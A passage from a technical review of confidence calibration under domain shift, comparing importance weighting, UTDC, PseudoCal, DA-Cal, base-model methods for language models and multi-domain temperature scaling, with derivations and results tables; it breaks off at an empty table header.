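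The consequence follows from a short identity. Let $r_i$ be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let bars denote averages over the source sample. Then

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\bar r+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,r)}{\bar w}$$

In the original easy/hard example, the source accuracy is 0.915, the covariance is −0.175 and the average weight is 1, so the weighted accuracy is 0.74. If accuracy does not vary with the weights, the covariance is zero and the weighted accuracy equals the source accuracy. Weighting then provides almost no information for raising the temperature.

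Weighting can even lower the temperature. Suppose the source images that most resemble clip art get lower confidence than the rest but are right just as often. Giving them more weight makes the classifier look less overconfident, so the fitted temperature is lower. This may be why weighting so often moved the temperature in the wrong direction on Office-Home, although Penso and Goldberger do not report confidence for the five groups.

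Their evidence does not establish their conclusion that the assumption behind importance weighting is wrong. If the weights are exact, the domains overlap and only covariate shift is present, the weighted source accuracy must equal the target accuracy. Here it stayed close to the source accuracy, which was higher than the target accuracy, so at least one of these conditions failed, but the test cannot identify which. Afrin and Shihab list four possible explanations when weighting fails: the label probabilities changed, the domains do not overlap, the density ratio is wrong, or the sample is too small. Random weights would also give five groups with equal accuracy. The published test covers only one task.

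Dong and colleagues prove that, under covariate shift, a classifier calibrated on the source stays calibrated on the target if and only if inputs with the same predicted probabilities have the same average true probabilities in both domains. Calibration can therefore carry over even when the inputs in the two domains are very different.

Afrin and Shihab found an even clearer case of ineffective weights with their language-model graders. They transferred calibrators between eight kinds of task, including mathematics, reading comprehension and programming, and estimated the weights from the words in the questions. For a typical transfer, the domain classifier separated the two tasks perfectly, but the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. Weighted and unweighted Platt scaling both had an average Brier score of 0.362. The same code had worked in their simulations, so a programming error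 is unlikely.

The effective sample size can be nearly full even when the domain classifier separates source and target perfectly. If every source example looks equally unlike the target, all the weights are tiny and similar, and rescaling them to average 1 makes them nearly equal. Afrin and Shihab infer that the tasks' vocabularies do not overlap. That is plausible for mathematics and programming, but perfect separation is weak evidence for it. They trained the domain classifier on 24 source and 16 target texts without cross-fitting. A linear model with far more word features than texts can separate almost any two groups.

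### Who ran the tests

Researchers proposing rival methods ran all the re-tests of CPCS and TransCal. Penso and Goldberger propose UTDC, which fits the temperature to an estimate of target accuracy. Hu and colleagues propose PseudoCal, which calibrates on blended target images, and Dong and colleagues propose a new training loss. In each study, the proposed method ranks first on most tasks. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) repeats Penso and Goldberger's experiments with the same set-up and code, so it is not an independent check.

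The testers' stake in their own methods matters most for the margins by which those methods win. It matters less for the comparison between TransCal and source scaling, since neither belongs to the testers and a strong source baseline makes their own methods look less impressive. The re-tests also disagree about VisDA and Office-31, which a shared bias against TransCal would not explain. Popordanoska and colleagues, who also had a rival method, found TransCal worse than source scaling on three of four datasets, but they tested it under label shift, which TransCal was not designed for.

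Neglect is a more serious concern than deliberate bias. Authors have little reason to find out why a competitor's method fails, and temperatures within 5% of 1 on three tasks in a row should have prompted a closer look. Wang and colleagues had the opposite incentive when they tested their own method. Together, the results suggest that TransCal can work very well but that its success on a new pair of domains is unpredictable. Source scaling is more consistent on Office-Home and DomainNet, but often leaves half or more of the removable error.

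### When to distrust the weights

Several checks need no target labels, and the example with unfamiliar inputs shows how much each can reveal.

The most direct check for missing overlap is the average weight on held-out source inputs before any rescaling or clipping, which is 0.6 in the example instead of 1. With 1,000 source inputs and exact weights, the standard error is about 0.025, so the shortfall would be obvious. An average near 1 is less informative, since alignment can hide missing overlap and errors in the domain classifier can cancel out.

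One should also measure how well the domain classifier separates held-out inputs, commonly with the AUROC, the chance that it gives a random target input a higher target probability than a random source input. A value near 1 means few source examples resemble the target, but a moderate value does not establish overlap. For example, the best possible domain classifier would have an AUROC of 0.75 in the original easy/hard example and only 0.82 in the version where 40% of the target is unfamiliar.

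Penso and Goldberger's grouping is easy to repeat because it uses only source labels. If accuracy and average confidence are about the same in every group, the weights will not help. If accuracy falls as the weights rise, the weights may help, but the fall could still be too small to make a difference.

It helps to compare the weighted temperature with the source temperature. A much lower weighted temperature is suspect if we expect accuracy to be lower on the target, as we usually do. A temperature that changes greatly when we retrain the domain classifier or start the optimiser from a different point is also suspect. A higher temperature can still be wrong, as it was when TransCal overshot on DomainNet.

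None of these checks can measure accuracy on inputs that the source lacks. Even a few target labels are valuable for that. In the example, 100 random target labels would estimate the accuracy as 0.585 with a standard error of about 0.05, so the weighted confidence of 0.775 would be almost four standard errors too high.

With fewer labels, it may be better to fit the temperature on them directly. Afrin and Shihab did this with 16 target labels per transfer. Over 448 transfers, the average improvement in the Brier score and the share of transfers that calibration made worse were:

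| Method | Improvement in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Platt scaling | 0.052 | 34% |
| Source temperature scaling | 0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling on 16 target labels | 0.171 | 9% |

Most of the gain over weighted Platt scaling comes from using temperature scaling, but the target labels help further. These labels mattered more for a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose Brier score was 0.232 without calibration. Platt scaling worsened that score by 0.052 when fitted on the source and improved it by 0.052 when fitted on 16 target labels.

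Formal guarantees need far more labels. Afrin and Shihab also built a test that flags a calibrator only when its target error must exceed a chosen limit, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. In simulations with a limit of 0.10, the test detected none of the harmful transfers with 128 labels from each domain, and 13% with 1,024.

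## Calibrating directly on unlabelled target data

Weighting methods use the target inputs only to weight source examples and then calibrate on the source. But calibration compares confidence with accuracy, and we can compute the classifier's confidence on the target inputs at any temperature without labels, so only the accuracy is unknown. In the easy/hard example, where every prediction has a logit margin of 4, a correct estimate of the target accuracy (0.74) would be enough to find the right temperature, 3.82.

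Unlabelled target data alone cannot determine a model's accuracy, because the same inputs could have labels that make every prediction right or every prediction wrong. Any estimate of accuracy therefore depends on an assumption that links inputs to labels, as Afrin and Shihab's proof also implies. The methods in this section avoid importance weights, but each relies on its own assumption.

Unsupervised temperature scaling, proposed in 2019, fits a temperature without labels. It uses the classifier's own probabilities to choose unlabelled examples to represent each class.

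### UTDC

Penso and Goldberger's method, UTDC (unsupervised target domain calibration), estimates overall accuracy on the target domain and uses source data to determine how accuracy varies with confidence.

1. Measure the accuracy $A_{\text{source}}$ on held-out source examples, and estimate the target accuracy $\hat A_{\text{target}}$.
2. Sort the source examples by confidence into $M$ bins of equal size, and measure the accuracy $A_m$ in each bin.
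3. Multiply every bin's accuracy by the same ratio to get an estimate for the target:

$$\hat A_m=A_m\cdot\frac{\hat A_{\text{target}}}{A_{\text{source}}}$$

4. Sort the target inputs into $M$ equal bins as well, and compute the average confidence $C_m(T)$ in each bin for a range of temperatures. Keep the $T$ that minimises $\sum_m|\hat A_m-C_m(T)|$.

Suppose that source accuracy is 0.80 in the less confident half of the predictions and 0.98 in the more confident half, or 0.89 overall. If the estimated target accuracy is 0.70, the ratio of target to source accuracy is 0.787, and multiplying by it gives estimated accuracies of 0.63 and 0.77 for the two halves of the target. UTDC chooses the temperature that brings the average confidence in each half closest to these values. It minimises adaptive ECE because that requires only the accuracy of each bin, whereas log-loss would require the label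 of each example.

### Estimating target accuracy

The simplest of the three accuracy estimators that Penso and Goldberger tried is average thresholded confidence (ATC). It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target inputs above the same threshold is the estimated target accuracy. For example, if a classifier is right on 80% of source examples, and 80% of source examples have a confidence above 0.65, the threshold is 0.65. If 60% of target inputs exceed 0.65, the estimated target accuracy is 60%. The ATC formula in Penso's doctoral thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (submitted in May 2025), mistakenly gives the share below the threshold as the accuracy, when that share is the estimated error.

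ATC effectively counts every prediction above the threshold as right and every prediction below it as wrong. The errors in this count cancel out on the source by construction, but they may not on the target. Suppose the hard inputs in the easy/hard example have varied confidences, all slightly lower than those of the easy inputs. The source accuracy is 91.5%, so the threshold is set so that all the easy inputs (90% of the source) and 15% of the hard ones lie above it. On the target, which is 40% easy and 60% hard, ATC therefore estimates an accuracy of 40% + 0.15 × 60% = 49%. The true accuracy is 74%, because the classifier gets many of the inputs below the threshold right. This example satisfies covariate shift, and exact importance weights would give the correct figure.

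The "Meta" estimator learns how a classifier's accuracy falls as images change. It makes 50 altered copies of the labelled source set using operations such as cropping, flipping and blurring, which preserve the labels. For each copy, it measures the classifier's accuracy and the copy's distance from the original set, computed from the mean and variance of the images' representations. It then fits a straight line to these 50 points and uses it to predict accuracy at the target set's distance. The estimator assumes that a real change of domain lowers accuracy about as much as artificial changes at the same distance.

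Projection norm, the third estimator, trains a new network on the classifier's own target predictions and estimates the classifier's error from how much the new network's parameters differ from the original's. It was the least accurate of the three on every dataset. The Meta estimator was off by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points on average, ATC by 3.4 to 5.1 and projection norm by 4.9 to 6.3. The Meta estimator was the most accurate on three datasets and ATC on VisDA.

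### UTDC's results

The table gives adaptive ECE in percent, averaged over three adapted networks, with the Meta estimator. One column uses the true target accuracy instead of the estimate, which separates the estimator's error from that of the rest of the method. The DomainNet row uses the complete results in Penso's thesis, and the Office-31 row again leaves out the combination with the implausible TransCal result.

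| Data | Before | UTDC | UTDC, true accuracy | Oracle | Share, source scaling | Share, UTDC | Share, true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 28.4 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 53% | 79% | 89% |
| Office-31 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 14% | 76% | 78% |
| VisDA | 31.6 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 30% | 80% | 99% |
| DomainNet | 16.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 37% | 62% | 71% |

UTDC recovered much more of the oracle's error reduction than source scaling did on all four datasets. On Office-Home, it did best with the CDAN variant, where the error fell from 31.3% to 7.9%. The oracle reached 5.2%, so UTDC recovered 90% of the reduction. For the two DANN networks, it recovered 82% and 64%. UTDC's temperatures for the CDAN variant averaged 2.50, much closer to the oracle's 2.86 than source scaling's 1.87 was, but they were still too low on eight of the nine tasks.

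These results do not depend on the choice of ECE, the metric UTDC minimises. For the CDAN variant, the log-loss fell from 3.40 to 1.95, compared with 1.92 for the oracle.

Errors in the estimated accuracy affect UTDC's calibration. The fit brings average confidence close to the estimated accuracy, and ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and true accuracy, so an estimate that is off by five points will usually leave an ECE of about five points or more. On VisDA, each point of error in the estimate added roughly one point of calibration error. Penso and Goldberger nevertheless describe UTDC as fairly insensitive to these errors, because all three estimators gave better calibration than the older methods did.

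UTDC also assumes one ratio for all bins, which causes a separate error. Suppose the true target accuracies in the earlier example are 0.50 and 0.90 instead of 0.63 and 0.77. The overall accuracy is still 0.70, but UTDC's estimate is 13 points too high for the less confident half and 13 points too low for the more confident half. This pattern is plausible because a classifier's most confident predictions may remain reliable while the others get much worse.

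Penso and Goldberger support the assumption with a plot for a single task, from clip art to product pictures. Their results suggest that it fails on another. From product pictures to real-world photographs, UTDC with the true accuracy had a calibration error of 11% to 15% on the three networks, about the same as source scaling. The oracle, which also minimises adaptive ECE, had an error of only 1% to 2%. Since the overall accuracy was exact, the accuracies of the individual bins were probably wrong. Occasionally an error in the estimated overall accuracy offsets the errors in the bins. For example, from clip art to art with the CDAN variant, the estimated accuracy gave a lower calibration error (8.1%) than the true one (10.2%).

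### How PseudoCal fits a temperature

Hu and colleagues' method, PseudoCal, never estimates the accuracy explicitly. It builds a labelled set out of target inputs and applies ordinary temperature scaling to it. To see what such a set must get right, consider how the log-loss of one example changes with $1/T$:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/T)}\bigl[-\log p_y(T)\bigr]=\sum_k p_k(T)\,z_k-z_y$$

The right-hand side is the average logit under the current probabilities minus the logit of the true class. When the prediction is correct, the true class has the largest logit, so the difference is negative and the loss keeps falling as $T$ falls. When the prediction is confident but wrong, the average is close to the largest logit and the true class's logit is below it, so the loss falls as $T$ rises. The fitted temperature balances these two effects.

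Two datasets will therefore give similar temperatures if the model has the same accuracy on both and its logits are similar across the two, for correct predictions and for wrong ones. This holds even if the examples look unrealistic.

Using each target input's predicted class as its label would not work, because every prediction would then count as right. With no mistakes to fit, confidence would rise to 100%, leaving an ECE equal to the error rate. Hu and colleagues tried this, and on one task with 67.52% accuracy, the ECE was 32.47%, almost exactly the error rate.

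PseudoCal produces wrong predictions by blending images:

1. Run the network on all target inputs and record the predicted classes.
2. Pair each input $x_i$ with an input $x_j$ that has a different predicted class, and blend them as $\tilde x=0.65\,x_i+0.35\,x_j$.
3. Label the blend with the predicted class of the dominant input, $x_i$.
4. Run the network on the blends, fit $T$ to their labels by log-loss, and use this $T$ on the real target inputs.

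If the network assigns the blend to another class, the blend counts as a wrong prediction. Hu and colleagues justify this by the cluster assumption, which holds that each class forms a dense group of inputs, with sparse regions at the boundaries between classes. An input far from a boundary is then likely to be classified correctly and keeps its class when blended with another, while an input near a boundary is likely to be misclassified and tends to lose its class when blended. The share of blends that keep their label should therefore be close to the network's accuracy.

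An example with one input variable shows how PseudoCal's implied accuracy depends on where the target inputs lie. The network's boundary is at 0, and the target inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A blend keeps its class if the dominant input is more than 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 times as far from the boundary as the other input. This is true of 73% of pairs, so the implied accuracy is 73%. If the inputs instead form two clusters, from −1 to −0.6 and from 0.6 to 1, every blend keeps its class and the implied accuracy is 100%. Neither calculation uses the true labels, so if the network had assigned the wrong class to each cluster, PseudoCal would make it completely confident in predictions that were all wrong.

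The mix ratio also affects how many blends keep their class, from nearly all of them at a ratio close to 1 to about half, in this example, at a ratio close to 0.5. Hu and colleagues found that values between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best and used 0.65 throughout. This choice rests on experiments, since no theorem guarantees that it makes the blends as accurate as the real predictions.

### PseudoCal's results in five settings

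Hu and colleagues tested PseudoCal in five settings. In the closed-set setting, both domains have the same classes, and in the partial-set setting some source classes are missing from the target. Two settings are source-free, meaning that the source data are unavailable during adaptation. SHOT, an adaptation method, starts from the trained source network itself, and DINE can only query that network for predictions. The fifth setting is segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene, with networks trained on computer-game or other synthetic images and not adapted. The table gives ECE in percent:

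| Setting and data | Before | PseudoCal | Oracle | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set, Office-Home, six networks | 17.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 80% |
| Closed-set, Office-31, six networks | 13.0 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 74% |
| Closed-set, VisDA, six networks | 16.2 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 77% |
| Closed-set, DomainNet, six networks | 13.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 87% |
| Partial-set, Office-Home, three networks | 14.8 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 76% |
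| Source-free, SHOT, DomainNet | 19.0 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 76% |
| Source-free, SHOT, photographs to sketches | 34.7 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 87% |
| Source-free, DINE, DomainNet | 23.2 | 13.2 | 1.6 | 46% |
| Source-free, DINE, photographs to sketches | 58.9 | 47.8 | 5.9 | 21% |
| Segmentation, computer-game to real streets | 7.9 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Segmentation, other synthetic to real streets | 23.1 | 16.0 | 4.5 | 38% |

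In the closed-set and partial-set settings, PseudoCal removed at least about three quarters of the removable error, while source scaling removed at most about half on the same networks. PseudoCal also lowered ECE from 11.5% to 3.6% on the vision transformer whose calibration TransCal had made worse.

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Penso and Goldberger tested the other's method, but the recovered shares allow a rough comparison. On Office-Home, PseudoCal recovered 89% with CDAN and UTDC recovered 90% with the CDAN variant.

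PseudoCal has a clear practical advantage in source-free settings, where UTDC and the weighting methods cannot run because they need source labels. *PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, presented the method mainly as source-free. Penso's thesis lists source-free calibration as an open challenge. PseudoCal makes good progress on it for SHOT but much less for DINE, although both networks were right on about two thirds of the DomainNet images. One possible reason is that DINE trains on blended images. This may help it keep the dominant class more often when images are blended, which would lead PseudoCal to overestimate its accuracy.

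The ablations fit the explanation that blends have to cross class boundaries. On nine tasks, the average ECE was 17.4% before calibration and 4.6% with PseudoCal. When Hu and colleagues blended only inputs with the same predicted class, ECE rose to 23.7%, presumably because such blends seldom change class. Strongly augmenting single images instead of blending them lowered ECE only to 15.4%.

PseudoCal fails when the network has learned too little about the target. Hu and colleagues applied it at several points during the training of one network. At 11% accuracy, it raised the ECE from 7.7% to 34.9%, but at 37% accuracy it lowered the ECE from 11.7% to 6.0%. The worst result came at the start of training, when accuracy was 2% and PseudoCal produced an ECE of 74%. Average confidence must have been about 76%, so most blends probably kept their class even though nearly all the predictions were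 wrong.

Hu and colleagues also warn that PseudoCal can increase an error that is already small. On Office-31 with DSLR as the target, this happened with two of the six networks. A handful of target inputs would also be too few to fit the temperature reliably. On the computer-game images, source scaling left an error of 4.6% and an ensemble of several networks left 2.7%, both lower than PseudoCal's.

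### A temperature for every pixel

A single temperature is a crude correction for segmentation, because a network may be reliable on roads but not on distant pedestrians in the same image. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small extra network to predict a temperature for each pixel from the image and its logits.

The temperatures have no target labels to learn from, so DA-Cal judges them by whether they help the segmentation network to adapt. Many adaptation methods for segmentation already train a network on its own target predictions. In each training round, DA-Cal

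1. divides the logits by the current temperatures and uses the resulting probabilities as training labels for one update of a temporary copy of the segmentation network;
2. tests the updated copy on images that combine source regions, which have true labels, with target regions labelled by the network's predicted classes;
3. adjusts the temperature network to lower the loss on these images, and then updates the real segmentation network.

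Li and colleagues justify this by claiming that for a perfectly calibrated network, training on its probabilities is equivalent on average to training on its predicted classes. This is true if the labels are drawn at random according to the true probabilities, but not if every label is the most likely class, as in their method. For example, if two classes have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the network predicts exactly these, its loss is 0.61 against the probabilities and 0.36 against the most likely class. Training on uncalibrated probabilities instead of classes cut one network's segmentation score from 68.3 to 61.3, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of poor calibration. Poor calibration may explain part of the drop, but perfect calibration would not make the two kinds of training equivalent.

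The measured results are good all the same. With three adaptation methods, the ECE in percent was:

| Task and adaptation method | Before | Source scaling | PseudoCal | DA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-game to real streets, DAFormer | 12.6 | 10.3 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Computer-game to real streets, MIC | 10.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Clear to bad weather, DAFormer | 22.8 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 12.2 |
| Fly to mouse tissue under the microscope, CAFA | 21.7 | 17.4 | 10.9 | 5.2 |

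DA-Cal had a lower ECE than PseudoCal in all 16 comparisons. Per-pixel temperatures explain only part of the difference, since a version of PseudoCal with local temperatures still had an error of 7.6% in the first row. DA-Cal also changes the segmentation network, whose score rose by 0.7 to 1.8 points, so some of the improvement may come from a better network instead of better temperatures. DA-Cal needs access to the training process, while PseudoCal works on any finished network.

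We cannot calculate recovered shares because Li and colleagues' "oracle" is a network trained with target labels rather than a temperature fitted with them. DA-Cal had a lower ECE than that network in some cases. Although Li and colleagues had a rival method to promote, their re-test supports PseudoCal, which beat source scaling in all 16 comparisons. Li and colleagues weight all classes equally in the ECE, so their values are not comparable with Hu and colleagues'.

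### Language models calibrated against their base models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and raises its accuracy on many tasks, but usually makes it overconfident. Because the base model is often better calibrated, another way to calibrate without labels is to use its confidence to estimate how often the post-trained model is right.

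Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, introduced a method of this kind called DACA. Both models answer a set of unlabelled multiple-choice questions. DACA keeps the questions on which they choose the same answer, and finds the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's:

$$\min_T\sum_{x\,:\,\text{same answer}}\;\sum_k p^{\text{base}}_k(x)\,\log\frac{p^{\text{base}}_k(x)}{p_k(x;T)}$$

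DACA leaves out the questions on which the models disagree because including them can make the post-trained model underconfident. Suppose the models agree on 80% of questions and are right on 85% of those. On the other 20%, the base model is right 20% of the time and the post-trained model 55%. Overall, the base model is right 72% of the time and the post-trained model 79%. If the base model is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence is also 72%, so matching the post-trained model's average confidence to it on all questions leaves the post-trained model underconfident by 7 points.

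Disagreements can also push the temperature up without limit. The derivative used for PseudoCal applies here if the true class's logit is replaced by the average of the post-trained model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Luo and colleagues state that for a question with $k$ options, the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below $1/k$, which is true for two options but not in general. For example, if the post-trained model gives four options logits of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the best temperature is about 3.4, even though the post-trained model's answer has a probability of only 0.2 under the base model. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, which is that the temperature is finite if the average logit weighted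 by the base model's probabilities (here 1.7) exceeds the plain average of the logits (here 1).

On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller model from Google. With two other small base models, the ECE was 7.8% and 8.0%. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, DACA lowered the average ECE of the post-trained Gemma-3-12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with labels lowered it to 9.7%, but the labels came from small validation sets for each subject, so this doesn't show that DACA is better than having plenty of labels.

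DACA fits a temperature on the questions where the two models agree, then applies it to every question, including those where they disagree and the post-trained model is probably less accurate. SupportCal tests whether leaving the disagreements out of the fit loses useful information. The models typically disagreed on 29% of the MedMCQA questions and 47% of the mathematics problems in MathQA. Adding back about half of the disagreements lowered the calibration error, but adding back all of them raised it again. This suggests that DACA's temperatures tend to be slightly too low.

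SupportCal therefore keeps the disagreements but gives them less weight. For each one, it divides the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer by the base model's probability for its own top answer. If these are 0.3 and 0.4, the ratio is 0.75. It then multiplies this ratio by the average of the same ratio over a few other base models, so an average of 0.8 would give a weight of 0.6. Agreements keep a weight of 1.

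Over 12 models on MedMCQA, the average ECE was 31.9% before calibration, 6.7% with DACA and 5.1% with SupportCal. Over seven models on MathQA, it was 26.4% before calibration, 7.8% with DACA and 5.7% with SupportCal. The ECE after calibration was much higher on tweet sentiment classification, at 16.6% with DACA and 15.1% with SupportCal. None of these tests includes a temperature fitted with labels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error a different temperature could remove.

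*BaseCal* (2026) takes the confidence directly from the base model by having it evaluate the post-trained model's answers. It had the best calibration of the unsupervised methods in 29 of 30 comparisons, with an average ECE of 16.4%. Another version uses less compute because it converts the post-trained model's internal features into base-model features instead of running the base model. It had an ECE of 18.6%.

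These methods need no labels, but they do not solve the problem of domain shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the standard setting as one where the unlabelled questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. A user can meet that condition by collecting questions from the target domain. The base model must also be well calibrated on that domain, which is harder to ensure because nobody can check it without labels. In the GPT-4o experiment, the three base models had calibration errors of 4.4%, 7.0% and 9.5%, and the better calibrated the base model was, the lower GPT-4o's error after DACA.

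## Calibrating for target domains not seen in advance

A company that sells a scan classifier to many hospitals may have to set the classifier's temperature before it has any scans from them. Without target inputs, the company cannot estimate density ratios or measure the classifier's confidence on the target domain. It needs either labelled data that differ from the training data in ways the target data might, or a rule that lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs as they arrive.

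### Corrupting the calibration images

The cheapest way to get labelled data from a changed domain is to damage the source images, because a noisy picture of a dog still shows a dog. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, do this as follows:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out source images, and choose ten evenly spaced accuracy levels from there down to chance.
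2. For each level, add Gaussian noise to every pixel and adjust its variance until the accuracy falls to that level.
3. Pool the ten copies, keep the original labels, and fit the calibrator on the pool.

If a ten-class classifier is right on 90% of the source images, its accuracy on the pool is about 50%, so the fitted temperature suits a target of intermediate difficulty. The temperature also has to work for errors that noise doesn't cause, so the logits of right and wrong predictions need to be much the same on noisy images as on the real target.

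Tomani and colleagues tested the calibrators on changes they had not used in the fit, such as rotation, blur and fog. The average ECE values, in percent, were:

| Data | Before | Source scaling | Temperature, noisy copies | Isotonic, source | Isotonic, noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four networks | 22.3 | 15.9 | 9.5 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, seven networks | 11.3 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 13.9 | 4.9 |

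Calibrating with noisy copies clearly improved temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 but helped less on ImageNet, where it raised one network's calibration error from 4.5% to 9.3%. On undamaged ImageNet images, calibration error with the new temperature was about as large as with no calibration. Isotonic regression avoided most of this problem, presumably because it can lower some confidences without changing others. But on all seven ImageNet networks, its log-loss with noisy copies was higher than with no calibration, so its low ECE overstates its quality.

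The test also favours the method because Tomani and colleagues pooled ten strengths of each change before computing the ECE, so the test data covered a range of difficulty similar to the calibration data. Pooling can also hide errors, because underconfidence on mildly changed images can cancel overconfidence on heavily changed ones.

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) use a single corruption, pixelation, in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*. Their surrogate temperature scaling fits one temperature on the original calibration images together with five increasingly pixelated copies. On VisDA, it lowered the average ECE of six adapted networks from 22.8% to 14.1%, while source scaling left it at 23.0%. On black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes, it barely improved on source scaling, with an ECE of 15.9% against 16.1%, probably because pixelated photographs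 are a poor stand-in for sketches.

A second version fits a separate temperature on each copy. When target images arrive, it uses the temperature from the copy on which the classifier's average confidence is closest to its average confidence on the target. About 100 unlabelled target images are enough to make this choice. The error on the sketches fell to 10.7%, but the average on Office-Home was 14.3%, slightly worse than no calibration. On four of the 12 Office-Home tasks, the result was identical to source scaling, which suggests the method selected the undamaged images. Domain adaptation had probably made these networks about as confident on the target as on the source, so the change no longer showed up in average confidence.

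### Learning from several labelled domains

Real changes of domain are better evidence than artificial ones, if labels exist for more than one domain. Gong, Lin and colleagues, in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, train a classifier on some domains, calibrate it on others and test it on one that they used for neither. They compare three rules:

- **Set-level:** fit one temperature on all the calibration domains together.
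- **Nearest cluster:** group the calibration images by their features, fit a temperature for each group, and give each new image the temperature of the group with the nearest centre.
- **Regression:** fit a linear function from the average features of each group to its temperature, and apply it to the features of each new image.

An ensemble averages the logits from all three. The ECE values in percent, with the recovered shares below them, were:

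| Data | Before | Source scaling | Set-level | Nearest cluster | Regression | Ensemble | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, 12 splits | 8.7 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Recovered share | | −38% | 39% | 36% | 36% | 45% | |
| DomainNet, 60 splits | 17.0 | 16.9 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Recovered share | | 0% | 61% | 70% | 51% | 69% | |

Most of the gain comes from the extra domains, since even a single temperature recovered 61% on DomainNet. Regression did worst there, probably because nine groups are far too few to fit a function of several hundred features.

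Gong and colleagues report a larger improvement for the Office-Home ensemble, 60%, because they measure it against source scaling, which had made calibration worse. They also report an ECE 8.9 points lower than TransCal's, but this comparison is uninformative because they copied TransCal's results from Wang and colleagues, who used different networks. Gong and colleagues' networks had an average ECE of 8.7% before any calibration, already well below the 15.4% they list for TransCal.

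The rules should transfer when the calibration domains cover the kinds of input found in the target. As this predicts, errors were lowest for domains in the middle of the range from least to most realistic. Real-world photographs are at the most realistic end, and when they were the Office-Home target, calibration raised the ECE from 4.9% to 7.5% with the set-level temperature and to 6.0% with the ensemble. The networks had been pretrained on photographs and were already well calibrated on them, so a temperature fitted on harder domains was too high.

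Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, also use regression but keep the domain labels. They fit a temperature $T_k$ on each domain $k$, then assign it to every image in that domain and solve

$$\min_\theta\sum_k\sum_i\bigl(\langle\Phi(x_{i,k}),\theta\rangle-T_k\bigr)^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer. A new image with features $\Phi(x)$ gets the temperature $\langle\Phi(x),\theta\rangle$, so nobody needs to know which domain it came from. Averaged over the networks they tested, the ECE on unseen domains was:

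| Data | Before (%) | One temperature for all domains (%) | Regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1, cells in different laboratory experiments | 23.8 | 12.9 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted photographs | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GLDv2, landmark photographs from different users | 12.1 | 10.1 | 9.3 |

Yu and colleagues prove a bound that is small when the rule works well on every known domain and the new domain resembles a mixture of them. The setup of the ImageNet-C test almost guarantees this condition, because they calibrated on the mildest and most severe corruptions and tested on the levels between. The cell images are a stronger test, because they calibrated on four experiments and tested on 14 new ones. On the landmarks, sampling noise may explain much of the remaining error, because they kept users with as few as 300 photographs and sorted each user's photographs into 20 bins. With 300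 predictions spread evenly over the bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a measured ECE of about 8%.

### Consistency between altered images

In *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that predictions tend to be overconfident if they change a lot when an image's appearance changes. They define an image's style as the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel in an early layer of the network, and its content as the features normalised by these statistics.

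1. Take two held-out source images of the same class, $i$ and $j$.
2. Combine the content of $i$ with the style of $j$, run the rest of the network, and record the probabilities $p^{\text{style}}$.
3. Combine the style of $i$ with the content of $j$, and record $p^{\text{content}}$.
4. Choose the temperature that minimises, on average over many pairs,

$$-\log p_y(T)+\lambda_1\,\text{KL}\bigl(p(T)\,\|\,p^{\text{style}}\bigr)+\lambda_2\,\text{KL}\bigl(p(T)\,\|\,p^{\text{content}}\bigr)$$

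Here $p(T)$ is the scaled prediction for the unaltered image $i$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The altered predictions do not depend on $T$. If the network is less sure about the altered images, the added terms push the temperature up.

Choi and colleagues tested this on four datasets with four domains each, using three as the source and the fourth as the target. They also re-tested the older methods. The recovered shares, calculated from their average errors, were:

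| Data | ECE before (%) | Oracle (%) | Source scaling | Noisy copies | Nearest cluster | Regression (Yu) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
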